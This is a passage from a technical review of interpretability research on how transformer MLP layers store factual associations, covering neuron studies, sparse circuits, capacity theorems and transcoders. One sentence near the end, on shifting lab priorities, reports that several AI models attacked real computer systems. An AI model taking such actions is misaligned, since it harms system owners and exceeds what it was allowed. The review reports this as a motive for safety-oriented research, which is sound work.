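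"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examines a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. The researchers sampled ten neurons from each layer and found the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower nine layers, most patterns were superficial, such as passages that end in "substitutes". In the upper layers, they were more often about a topic, such as television shows.

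The values were harder to interpret. The team converted each value into scores over the vocabulary and checked whether the top word matched the word that followed the passage that activated the neuron most strongly. In the upper layers, the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is thousands of times better than chance but still leaves most neurons without a match. In the lower ten layers, the rate was close to zero, perhaps because the conversion doesn't work there.

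This paper popularised the idea of MLP layers as lookup tables, but it found that most outputs combine many neurons. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical input. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word differed from the top word of every one of its neurons. When a neuron's top word did match the layer's, it was usually a very common word, such as "the" or "of".

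### Knowledge neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known claim that individual neurons store facts. It studies BERT, an older Google model that fills in blanks, using prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___".

They scored each neuron by raising its activation w from zero to its normal value w̄ in 20 steps and adding up how strongly the probability P of the right answer responded:

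score = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα.

The researchers define a neuron's score as the amount the answer's probability would fall if only that neuron's activation dropped to zero. They kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the best one. Some of these might respond to a prompt's wording instead of the fact, so the researchers repeated the search with about nine phrasings of each fact and kept only the neurons that turned up for most of the phrasings.

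The method identified an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact across 27,738 facts. Setting them to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Setting neurons chosen only for their high activation to zero reduced the probability by just 1.5%.

These neurons affect the answers, but the experiment doesn't show that a fact is stored in four neurons. The team adjusted the number of phrasings that had to share a neuron until the average was between two and five, so the small number is partly a result of the method. Setting all of a fact's knowledge neurons to zero also left the right answer with about 70% of its original probability.

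The neurons are also in the wrong place to be looking up an entity. Dai and colleagues examined only the neurons at the blank, where BERT has to give its answer, and most of the ones they found were in the top layers. In the three-step account of recall, the MLP layers at the name have already done their work by then. That account comes from models that read only from left to right, so it may not carry over to BERT exactly. But other results in the paper also suggest that these neurons help to produce an answer and do not recognise an entity:

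- Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared only 0.09.
- On text from the web, the neurons had an average activation of 0.485 at a blank where the fact's answer belonged. At a random blank in text about the same entity, it was 0.019.
- The team took the 20 neurons that recurred most often among place-of-birth facts and set their output vectors to zero. BERT's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, roughly doubled on place-of-birth facts but rose by only 1% on other relations.

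A neuron that helps predict many people's birthplaces is more likely to encode something like "a city belongs here" than a fact about one person.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. They had BERT choose a determiner in sentences such as "Carl cures those horses". The search found one neuron for "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". These neurons were about as localised as knowledge neurons and were in the same upper layers.

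When the team set the plural neuron to zero, words such as "several" and "both" became less likely. So did "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more common with plurals. The neuron therefore seems to track which words tend to occur together as well as the grammatical rule.

Editing the grammar neurons changed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite another team's tests of editing knowledge neurons. Those edits produced the intended new answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. In Dai's tests, the rate was 34.4%.

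Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. That conclusion depends partly on what counts as knowledge. They expect a model that has learned that Canada's capital is Rome to also produce the reverse, that Rome is the capital of Canada, and they expect edits to carry over to synonyms. With a different editing method, they got GPT-2 XL to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". A one-way table from names to attributes would fail both tests but could still recall facts very well. More important for the lookup question, this search finds neurons that promote certain words at the blank, whether those words follow from a fact or a grammatical rule.

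### Phrases spread over several neurons

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studies detokenization, the early step that knowledge neurons do not capture. It applies sparse probes, simple classifiers that take only a few neurons as input, to seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

They tested 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security", that mean something quite different from their separate words. For each phrase, they found many neurons that looked like AND gates for that phrase alone, firing on it but not on other phrases containing just one of its words.

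On a wider range of text, the same neurons fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responds to "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at the strongest examples, as the students in the key-value study did, might have concluded it was a neuron for German.

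Several such neurons together can still identify a phrase. The team added up the activations of three neurons that respond to "social security", and the total separated that phrase almost perfectly from all the other word combinations they observed. This works because only one phrase can end at a given token. Suppose three neurons each fire on 1% of a million phrases, or 10,000. If the three sets are unrelated, only about one phrase will activate all three. A model can therefore recognise far more phrases than it has neurons, even though no single neuron is reliable.

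The weights fit this explanation. Neurons in the early layers tend to combine large input weights with strongly negative biases, as an AND gate requires. The team take this as a sign that the first quarter of the layers uses much more superposition than the rest.

The probes show that the information is available in the sum of the three neurons, but not that later layers use it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that probing provides little evidence about causes. Still, the result is similar to what the athlete study found for names. The two studies used different methods, although Nanda worked on both.

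Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that fire on the names of athletes in a particular sport. When they averaged each neuron's activation over every token in the vocabulary, most of these neurons responded to the sport in general, including its athletes' names, much like the baseball neuron in the athlete study. The hockey neuron seems to be about Canada.

### Small circuits

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) compares neurons with sparse autoencoder features and finds that neurons can give equally small explanations. This challenges the view that neurons are a poor basis for explaining a model.

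A circuit here is a set of neurons, or features, that is enough to produce some behaviour. To test one, the team replaced everything outside it with average activations. They then calculated

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) ÷ (m(whole model) − m(nothing)),

where m is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one, and "nothing" means that they averaged out the circuit as well. If the preference is 4 in the whole model, 0 with everything averaged out and 3.6 with only the circuit left, faithfulness is 90%. They also did the reverse, averaging out the circuit and keeping the rest. A good circuit leaves little of the preference behind when it is gone.

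Their biggest improvement came from treating the activations before an MLP layer's second matrix (the "down-projection") as the neurons, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier comparisons had used the individual numbers in the layer's output, each of which already mixes thousands of neurons. The athlete study had examined the activations before the down-projection, so this change corrects an unfair comparison and doesn't conflict with that study's results.

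They also changed how they chose the neurons. The common method, integrated gradients, averages a neuron's effect over several partial activations, which is slow and noisy. Their alternative, RelP, treats each nonlinear function as multiplication by the factor it applied on that prompt. A neuron's score is then its activation times the gradient of the answer in this simplified model.

A neuron in Llama 3.1 multiplies two numbers together, so RelP has to correct for double counting. If the numbers are 3 and 4, the result is 12. Multiplying each number by its gradient gives contributions of 3 × 4 and 4 × 3, which add up to 24. RelP halves the gradients so that the contributions add up to 12.

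The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". The team chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. About 200 of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness, which matched the autoencoders.

The connections were less sparse. When Arora and colleagues started with the top 1,000 neurons and removed the weaker links between them, they had to keep about 100,000 links for faithfulness to stay above 80%, too many for a person to read in a diagram. They also compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, not with transcoders. They complain that Anthropic's comparison of transcoders with neurons kept the neurons above an activation threshold instead of selecting them by their effect on the answer.

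### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The paper also includes a case study that requires stored facts, unlike subject-verb agreement. The team put 50 questions to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer this one, the model has to recall that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.

On the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the team's threshold. The team picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written in earlier work, and sorted these neurons into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those Anthropic had found with transcoders in a different model.

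Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that matched the group's label. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

This is good evidence that some neurons have an understandable role in recall. But the most striking one, the "say a capital" neuron, doesn't contain the link from Texas to Austin. Like the knowledge neurons in BERT, it represents a type of answer and works for many states.

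The two neurons nearest to the entity, in the Dallas group, are less specific than the group's name suggests. According to their descriptions, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. The model may identify Dallas through a combination of such neurons, or it may not need to identify Dallas precisely, since any neuron for places in Texas is enough to find the state. It can't find an athlete's sport from their name in a similar way.

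The team also left 234 of the 257 neurons out of the readable circuit they drew. They did not measure the faithfulness of the remaining 23, so some of the lookup may well happen in the omitted neurons.

### Grouping neurons automatically

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces this manual selection with an automatic system. For each neuron in a circuit, it calculates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely answer. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects. A language model writes a label for each group, and another model predicts the group's behaviour from the label alone.

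For groups that people had already assembled by hand, the automatic labels predicted which words activate a group about as well as an expert's labels did, with an average correlation of 0.77 compared with 0.78. The automatic labels were better at predicting a group's effect on the answer, at 0.81 compared with 0.65.

The team ran ADAG on all the capitals questions, using 64 groups. In the Dallas example, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting a group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma", probably the start of "Oklahoma City", to 22.1%. Without a group labelled "capital city first token", the model gave "Texas" a probability of 93.4%.

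The groups affect the answer roughly as their labels suggest, and nobody had to choose the neurons that looked meaningful. But most groups had little effect when removed alone, and "Austin" remained the top answer even without the "Dallas Texas" group, so other neurons must carry some of the same information.

The labels also describe only what the neurons do on questions about state capitals. A neuron in the "Dallas Texas" group could respond to a dozen unrelated names in other text, as the "social security" neurons do, and ADAG could not detect this from these 50 prompts.

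### How a dense table produces small circuits

The same problem applies to any circuit for a single fact. If a layer with 10,000 neurons stored the sports of 5,000 athletes, using 50 randomly chosen neurons for each, a circuit for Michael Jordan would contain only 50 neurons, or 0.5% of the layer. Yet each neuron would help store the sports of 25 unrelated athletes on average.

The difference appears only across many athletes. Together, the circuits for 100 athletes would cover about 3,900 neurons, and those for 1,000 would cover more than 99% of the layer.

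For subject-verb agreement, the 200 neurons chosen on some sentences also work on new ones, because every sentence in the test depends on the same distinction between singular and plural. Recalling an athlete's sport is similar at the output, where the answer is the same for all baseball players and they can share a neuron for it, but each athlete is a separate case when the model processes the name.

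Testing a small number of entities can make a dense table look like a set of dedicated neurons. If we traced 50 of the 5,000 athletes in the imaginary layer, about 2,200 neurons would appear in at least one circuit. Nearly nine in ten of those would appear in exactly one circuit, so each would seem to belong to a single athlete. To tell the two arrangements apart, researchers would need to trace the same relation for thousands of entities and check whether entities that share a neuron have anything else in common.

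## What theory says about how an MLP can store facts

The neuron studies traced too few entities to show how a model's facts are organized overall. Theorists instead ask what an MLP layer needs in order to store facts. One argument is that arbitrary facts leave no meaningful intermediate steps to find. Researchers have also built fact-storing layers by formula, and the most efficient ones have no unit for an individual entity such as Michael Jordan. But efficiency may not matter much in a real model, and some of these layers can be described in understandable terms even though their individual neurons can't.

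### Why arbitrary facts leave nothing to find

Google DeepMind makes the argument in *How to Think About Interpreting Memorisation*, the fourth post about the athlete study. The post defines a task as pure memorisation if the examples you have seen don't help you predict new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help you guess which team Donovan Mitchell plays for.

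The post then distinguishes microfeatures from macrofeatures. A microfeature describes a single input or a small cluster of closely related ones, such as "is Michael Jordan". A macrofeature describes many inputs, such as "first name is George". To show the difference, the team drew two sets of coloured points. In the first, they assigned the colours at random, so a network can only memorise each point's colour. In the second, the points form nine clusters in a checkerboard pattern, so a network can use a macrofeature, cluster membership, to predict the colour of a new point.

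In pure memorisation, no macrofeature available before the lookup can help, because one that did would also help with new examples, and the task would not be pure memorisation. "Plays basketball" would help, but it is the answer the model is trying to look up, so the team exclude it, along with anything the model could only derive from it.

This limits what a neuron in the middle of the lookup can represent. It might represent a macrofeature that is irrelevant to the sport. Pythia's lookup layers contain some of these, because the residual stream carries "first name is George" throughout. Otherwise, the neuron responds to some mixture of individual athletes. Suppose its activation is 3 on LeBron James, 1 on the baseball player Aaron Judge, and some other value on each remaining athlete. That list of activations describes the neuron exactly, and the layer's output is a weighted sum of such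 lists. Training has found weights that make the sum give the correct sport for each athlete, which doesn't require any individual list to be meaningful.

We could write the same kind of list for a neuron in an image classifier, but that list often has a better summary, such as "images with a vertical edge on the left". Google DeepMind argue that for pure memorisation, the list is the only description. If so, we could explain the layer only by writing out the whole table of names and sports, not as a series of meaningful steps. They don't find this surprising, since an ordinary lookup table has no internal structure to interpret either.

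Most of this follows from the definition of pure memorisation. The conclusion rules out helpful features that many athletes share, but it allows a neuron that responds only to Michael Jordan, because "is Michael Jordan" is a microfeature. A layer made of such neurons would be the table, with one row per neuron, and an entity-to-attribute path would be one of its rows. The argument is therefore compatible with readable paths, but it gives no reason to expect a model to keep its table in that form.

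Nanda and colleagues also trained toy models to map pairs of integers to arbitrary labels. Unlike with athletes, they knew all the data and could generate as much as they liked. They reported in the first post that the toy models were no easier to interpret, with no internal sparsity or meaningful intermediate states. They referred readers to the fourth post for details, but it doesn't include this work. It is hard to give the result much weight without knowing how large the models were or how the team searched them.

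A table without meaningful steps could still have a simple layout. The team suggest that each neuron might be a weak, independent classifier, with the layer adding up the votes. Suppose 10,000 neurons each classify athletes into one of two sports and are right 51% of the time. On average, the right sport wins by 200 votes, with a standard deviation of about 100, so the majority is right for almost 98% of athletes. Inspecting one of these neurons would not reveal that it carried any information about sport. Ruling out one such hypothesis leaves many similar ones that are often harder to test, as the team found with single-step detokenization.

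### How arbitrary real facts are

Few real facts are completely arbitrary. Google DeepMind use the term "memorisation with rules of thumb" for learning facts that only partly follow a rule. For example, a model can form most English plurals by adding an "s", but has to memorise exceptions such as "children". Google DeepMind expect to find interpretable features for the rule and an uninterpretable remainder for the exceptions.

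A single token in an athlete's name can hint at their sport, and the name's cultural origin may correlate with it. But Pythia predicts the sport much better than the researchers would expect from such hints, so it must also have memorised many of these facts.

Facts can also depend on each other. In another of the researchers' toy datasets, each point has a colour and a shape. Neither follows a pattern on its own, but blue points are nearly always circles and red ones nearly always crosses, so learning both together takes less memory than learning them separately. Teams and sports are similarly related. The main American leagues in baseball, basketball and American football have 92 teams between them, so specifying an athlete's team takes log₂ 92 ≈ 6.5 bits, and specifying the sport separately takes another 1.6. A model that stores the team can derive the sport by a rule that holds for every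 player on it, which saves about a fifth of the storage. "Plays for the Chicago Bulls" would then be a useful intermediate feature, although the step from the name to the team would still be arbitrary. Pythia doesn't obviously do this, since Michael Jordan's sport and league overlapped so little in the nine-fact test.

Famous people might also each have their own feature. A neuron in Pythia 2.8B has 2,560 input weights and 2,560 output weights, however many facts it stores. Using all 5,120 to store one obscure pitcher's sport would be wasteful, but Michael Jordan has many more attributes worth storing, and a single output vector can promote all of them at once. This would fit the neurons Yona and colleagues found for popular entities, though the nine-fact test again showed no sign of this for Jordan.

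Cammarata raises a more general challenge in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire (October 2026). Cammarata argues that most neurons are understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that researchers were wrong to think networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. The essay's main example is InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer once seemed almost entirely uninterpretable. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. However, images are full of macrofeatures that help a classifier, so this result is only weak evidence about neurons that store arbitrary facts about names.

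### One weight per fact

Some philosophers describe recall as if MLPs normally stored facts in a readable arrangement, with one large weight for each fact in the simplest case. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) imagine a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge on a single neuron. The neuron's output weights add the facts, perhaps 0.9 times the direction for San Francisco, 1.0 times "completed in 1937" and 0.8 times "designed by Joseph Strauss".

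Beckmann and Queloz call this account idealised because features rarely line up with neurons, but they also write that interpretability research has validated the mechanism. The studies they cite support different parts of it. The athlete study and the work by Geva and colleagues showed where MLP layers add attributes, but neither found an entity feature with the attributes in its output weights. The evidence for the entity feature comes from Anthropic's transcoder studies, so the account isn't independent support for the paths that transcoders produce.

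In a single-author paper, Beckmann acknowledges another difficulty, which is that we can read any matrix multiplication in two ways. Each output number is a weighted combination of the inputs, which looks like detecting a pattern. The whole output is also a sum of stored vectors, each scaled by one input, which looks like recalling information. Both descriptions fit the same arithmetic, so the fact that we can describe a layer as recalling facts is not evidence about that layer.

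To make the difference testable, Beckmann proposes a connectivity ratio for each output feature k:

CRₖ = maxᵢ |wᵢₖ| ÷ Σᵢ |wᵢₖ|,

where wᵢₖ is the weight from input feature i. A ratio near 1 means that one input dominates, which would suggest recall. A ratio near 0 means that many inputs contribute, which would suggest that the layer is combining features. Since neurons mix several features, researchers would first have to extract features with a tool such as a transcoder.

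The ratio is misleadingly low for attributes that many entities share. If a perfectly readable layer had 500 basketball players, each with a feature that has a weight of 1 to "plays basketball", the ratio for that attribute would be 1/500, or 0.002, and the test would classify an ideal lookup table as feature combination. Beckmann mentions a variant that would fix this by scaling each weight by how active its input is on a particular prompt. Only Michael Jordan's feature would be active on his name, so the ratio would be 1. Beckmann proposes both measures as future work and doesn't apply either to a trained model.

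### Storing facts in random directions

The simplest efficient construction has no entity units at all. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, give every entity x a random vector eₓ of length 1 with d numbers, and every answer y a random vector u_y of the same kind. They store all the facts in one matrix by adding up a term for each:

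W = Σₓ u_f(x) eₓᵀ,

where f(x) is the right answer for x. To recall a fact, multiply W by the entity's vector and choose the answer whose vector best matches the result.

This works because random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular. When we multiply W by Michael Jordan's vector, his own term contributes 1 to the score of the right answer. Every other fact contributes a small error, the product of two overlaps that are each about 1/√d. The errors have random signs, so N facts produce interference of about √N/d. With d = 2,560, as in Pythia 2.8B, and 100,000 facts, that is about 0.12, which is small compared with 1. The memory could store only 2,560 facts if the vectors had to be exactly perpendicular. With nearly perpendicular vectors, its capacity grows roughly in proportion to d², which is 6.6 million here, before constants and logarithmic factors.

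Nichani and colleagues assume that every entity has a different answer, but many athletes play the same sport. If many entities share an answer, their terms all point in the same direction and the errors no longer spread out, so the matrix's capacity may be as low as d.

An MLP layer can reduce the interference. In a sketch of their construction, Nichani and colleagues give the neurons random input vectors and choose the output vectors by formula, so that the layer returns approximately

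Σₓ′ u_f(x′) (eₓ · eₓ′)ᵏ.

Raising the overlaps to a power k leaves the right entity's overlap at 1 and shrinks the rest. With k = 3, for example, an overlap of 0.1 becomes 0.001. A layer with m neurons can then store a number of facts proportional to m × d, again up to logarithmic factors. The full proof uses a more complicated version. Each neuron's output vector is a sum over all the facts, so every neuron helps to store every fact, and no single neuron or small group of neurons represents an entity.

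Nichani and colleagues also trained small memories by gradient descent and measured how many facts each could store with 99% accuracy. This capacity grew with network size as the theory predicts. The result shows that training can use the available space about as well as the formula does, but not that the trained weights resemble the formula's.

They extended the analysis to a one-layer transformer that has to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and give the right answer. The model can store the facts in the MLP layer or in attention, as long as one of them has enough parameters. In the attention-only version, the subject promotes all of its own attributes and the relation promotes all of its possible answers. The model picks the right answer because it is the only one that both promote, much as Chughtai and colleagues observed in Pythia. In the version with an MLP, the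 layer receives the sum of the subject's and relation's vectors and looks up the pair, which it can do only after both have appeared.

The order in which a model learns may help explain why some parts of recall are easier to interpret than others. Nichani and colleagues proved that, for a simplified attention model, if there are many more subjects than relations, training first produces a model whose output doesn't depend on the subject. It would answer a question about the capital of France with the capital of a random country. The model learns the individual facts only later. The interpretable neurons in the earlier studies often represent a type of answer, such as "say a capital", which is what a model at this intermediate stage would have to represent.

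If each of N facts has M equally likely answers, storing all of them takes at least N log₂ M bits, however they are arranged. A model without enough space does best to store the most common facts first. This determines which facts a small model should store, but not whether each fact has its own units.

### More efficient layers

The guarantee that Nichani and colleagues proved for the MLP is far from this limit. According to *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), the guarantee could fall short by a factor of about (log F)¹¹ for F facts, which is in the trillions for a million facts. The construction works much better in practice than the guarantee suggests, but trained language models seem to store facts at a rate that scales optimally, so researchers wanted a construction that could do the same.

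Dugan and colleagues split the problem into an encoder and a decoder. They first give every possible answer a code much shorter than its full vector. The encoder, a small MLP, takes an entity's vector and produces exactly the code of its answer. The decoder, a matrix, expands that code into a vector that matches the right answer better than it matches any other.

A rough count of the weights shows why this is efficient. For each number in the code, the encoder must satisfy one equation per fact, so F facts require about F adjustable weights. The length of the code only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of answers. If there are about as many answers as facts, the total is on the order of F log F weights, each with a fixed number of bits, which matches the lower limit. In tests, these layers needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the earlier construction.

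All baseball players get the same code in the middle of this layer, so a probe could read the sport there, even if the code is spread over several numbers. The construction doesn't assign any neuron in the encoder to a particular entity, so it represents the attribute but has no entity-to-attribute units.

Dugan and colleagues also found that a measure of how easy the answers' vectors are to tell apart predicted how large a layer had to be, with an R² above 97%, both for the layers they built and for ones trained by gradient descent. Trained layers, too, evidently need to be larger when the answers' vectors are harder to tell apart. But two layers can need the same number of parameters and still compute the answers differently, so the result is only weak evidence that trained layers contain an encoder and a decoder.

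In July 2026, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, published a construction with a formula for every weight. It is called Hebbian because, like the matrix memory above, it stores each fact by adding the product of an input pattern and an output pattern. Every neuron r has two random input vectors, aᵣ and gᵣ, and its activation on x is (aᵣ · x)(gᵣ · x). To get its output vector, multiply each answer's vector by the neuron's activation on the matching entity, and add up the results. With enough neurons, the layer returns approximately

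Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · x)²,

where kᵢ is the vector for entity i and vᵢ is the vector for its answer.

For random vectors, the right answer scores higher than its closest competitor by at least 1 − C√(F log F ÷ md), where C is a constant. The 1 comes from the fact itself, and the subtracted term is interference from the other facts. A layer with W weights can therefore store on the order of W/log W facts, which is optimal. Garcia and colleagues point out that storing each fact in its own neuron scales worse, because every fact uses a full set of input and output weights.

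This margin matters inside a transformer because attention delivers an imprecise version of the entity's vector. Garcia and colleagues put trained MLP layers into a transformer block and found that the block recalled stored facts reliably only when the right answer outscored the others by a clear margin.

The neurons in the Hebbian layer are not meaningful individually, because their input vectors are random and their output vectors mix all the facts. The sum above is still readable, because for each entity it has a term (kᵢ · x)² that detects the entity and a vector vᵢ that supplies the attribute. A transcoder trained on this layer could learn one unit for each term and reproduce the layer well. Its paths would correctly describe what the layer computes, even though the layer has no corresponding parts.

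Garcia and colleagues prove something stronger, which shows how little such a description may reveal. Write any MLP layer as MLP(x) = Bφ(x), where φ(x) lists the neurons' activations and B is the output matrix. Choose F example inputs xᵢ, and let S be the average of φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ over them. If S has an inverse, then

(1/F) Σᵢ MLP(xᵢ) φ(xᵢ)ᵀ S⁻¹ φ(z) = B S S⁻¹ φ(z) = MLP(z).

The left side is a lookup table that compares the new input z with every example and adds up the examples' outputs, weighted by those comparisons. The equality is exact for every z and any set of examples varied enough for S to have an inverse. We could therefore write the same layer as a table of athletes or as a table of film titles, given enough of either. This means we can't use the equality to determine which entries the model itself uses.

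### Facts in the entity vectors

All these constructions take the entity vectors as given. In the geometric picture, training shapes the vectors so that each is a sum of the entity's attributes, and the MLP only has to select one. A ReLU can do this easily. Suppose x is a number between 0 and 1 that encodes part of an attribute, and g is 1 if the prompt asks for that attribute's relation and 0 otherwise. Then ReLU(x + g − 1) equals x when g is 1 and 0 when g is 0.

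Ravfogel and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers, 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. For each relation, they matched subjects to attributes at random. The model learned all 16 relations with 128-dimensional vectors when the vectors were trained, but needed 512 dimensions when they were random and fixed. With the MLP kept at 64 neurons, the required dimension grew only logarithmically with the number of subjects when the vectors were trained, and roughly linearly when they were fixed.

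This moves the facts from the MLP to the subject vectors without compressing them. Sixteen random one-to-one matchings of 4,096 items contain about 690,000 bits, and the table of subject vectors contains about 520,000 numbers. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of parameters is similar.

Their best evidence that the MLP is only a selector is still the test in which a frozen model read out new facts from new subject vectors. To make these vectors, they fitted a linear map for each relation that reads the attribute from a subject's vector, then calculated vectors from which the same maps would read the new attributes. In a separate test, they changed one attribute in the model's internal vector. The MLP's output changed to match when the prompt was about the corresponding relation, and the answers for other relations mostly stayed the same.

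The mistakes of models with too little space also fit. With 16 relations and only 24 to 48 numbers per vector, 78–84% of the errors were a different attribute of the right subject, compared with 0.37% by chance. This is like giving Michael Jordan's team when asked for his birthplace. At a similar accuracy, such mistakes made up 39% of errors in models with fixed random vectors, compared with 84%. Researchers could look for the same pattern in language models, but Ravfogel and colleagues have not yet done so.

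In this arrangement, the entity's own vector encodes its attributes, so the MLP doesn't have to look them up. A simple map can read each attribute from the vector, and the MLP's gates depend on the relation. These parts are interpretable, but they are not entity-to-attribute units.

Ravfogel and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on five pretrained models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. They tried to read the attributes of companies, buildings, programming languages and films, as well as people, from the vector at the last token of the name. At the best layer, the scores ranged from 0.44 for films to 0.58 for companies, while people scored 0.69. On an independent set of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, the readout's top choice was right 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer.

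These results show that a probe can read the attributes, but not how the attributes got there. The Hebbian layer also adds an answer's vector to its output, so the same probe would succeed after a lookup in a completely dense table. A large model could well use both mechanisms, a table at the name and a selector afterwards.

Some questions chain facts together, such as asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. If the model uses the selector alone and doesn't write out the intermediate answer, an entity's vector has to include the attributes of its attributes. With 16 relations, the vector has to cover 256 possible two-step answers and 4,096 three-step ones. The alternative in Ravfogel and colleagues' analysis is a wide MLP that stores a table of every subject and relation.

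### 2,400 bits in 262 million weights

The athlete study shows how far these capacity results are from deciding the question for a real model. Choosing between three sports takes at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so the sports of 1,500 athletes take about 2,400 bits, or 300 bytes. The five MLP layers in the lookup have

5 layers × 2 matrices × 2,560 × 10,240 ≈ 262 million weights,

or about 110,000 for every bit.

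The number of athletes alone therefore can't have forced Pythia to spread them over shared neurons, because the five layers have 51,200 neurons, enough to give each athlete 34 of their own. But the layers also store other things. If each of the 50,000 or more facts that Pythia may know were about a different entity, one neuron per entity would use up nearly all the neurons in these layers. The pressure to share neurons comes from everything the model has to learn, so we can't estimate it from the athletes alone.

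The surplus also doesn't make dedicated neurons likely. Once earlier layers have turned the names into 1,500 linearly independent vectors, a matrix with 3 × 2,560 = 7,680 weights can assign any sport to any of them, and no part of that matrix corresponds to an individual athlete. Sums of first-name and surname vectors aren't linearly independent in general, so the model still needs nonlinear layers first, as it does in hash and lookup.

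An enormous number of settings of the 262 million weights produce the same 1,500 answers about athletes' sports, including some with one neuron per athlete and some where every neuron contributes to every athlete. Knowing the answers therefore reveals almost nothing about how the weights are arranged. Training selects among these settings, and a capacity theorem proves only that a suitable one exists.

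The calculation limits how short an explanation of the table can be. If the sports are really arbitrary, a complete description needs at least about 300 bytes on average, so listing each athlete with a sport is already close to the shortest possible description. Arbitrary facts have no general principle behind them, so an explanation made of 1,500 separate entity-to-attribute paths would not mean that one had been missed.

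### Leaving the lookup closed

For many purposes, we may not need to know how the lookup table works. Google DeepMind researchers advise treating it as a black box, and they doubt a partial explanation would be much use. Even if they learned that the neurons combine like an ensemble of weak classifiers, it isn't clear how anyone could use that knowledge without meaningful intermediate steps. They suggest asking why a model gives an answer instead of how. Influence functions, for example, estimate how much each training example contributed to that answer.

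Two leading laboratories have also moved away from the larger goal of explaining whole networks. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* their team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at different levels of abstraction.

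Lindsey's reasons for the change of priorities have little to do with factual recall, so the change is not evidence that MLP lookups are unreadable. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss signs of trouble. Several models have also behaved badly, for example by attacking real computer systems, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The change does fit the black-box approach, since an investigator can often study what a model does with a recalled fact without knowing which neurons supplied it. That approach is less satisfactory for someone who wants to correct or remove a single fact, because changing shared weights can affect other facts stored in them.

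## How transcoders turn an MLP layer into feature paths

Transcoders are an attempt to describe the lookup in understandable steps instead of treating it as a black box. Researchers train a second, much wider network to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, with only a few of the new network's units active at a time. They then trace the links between those units instead of between neurons.

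### Why sparse autoencoders are not enough

One sparse autoencoder on an MLP layer's input and another on its output would show which features go in and which come out, but not how the layer turns one set into the other. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a typical autoencoder feature combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing how one input feature affects one output feature may require tracking all of those neurons.

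Researchers can still measure a link on a single prompt. If an earlier feature has activation z and a later one has activation z′, a standard estimate of the earlier feature's contribution is

z × ∂z′/∂z,

its activation times the slope of the later activation. The slope passes through the MLP layer, so it depends on which neurons the prompt has switched on. The hand-built AND neuron for Michael Jordan is a simple example. On his name, its preactivation is 1, and strengthening the "Michael" direction slightly raises the neuron's output by the same amount, so the slope is 1. On "George Brett" the preactivation is −1, the same change has no effect, and the slope is 0. No single number describes the link from "Michael" to "basketball".

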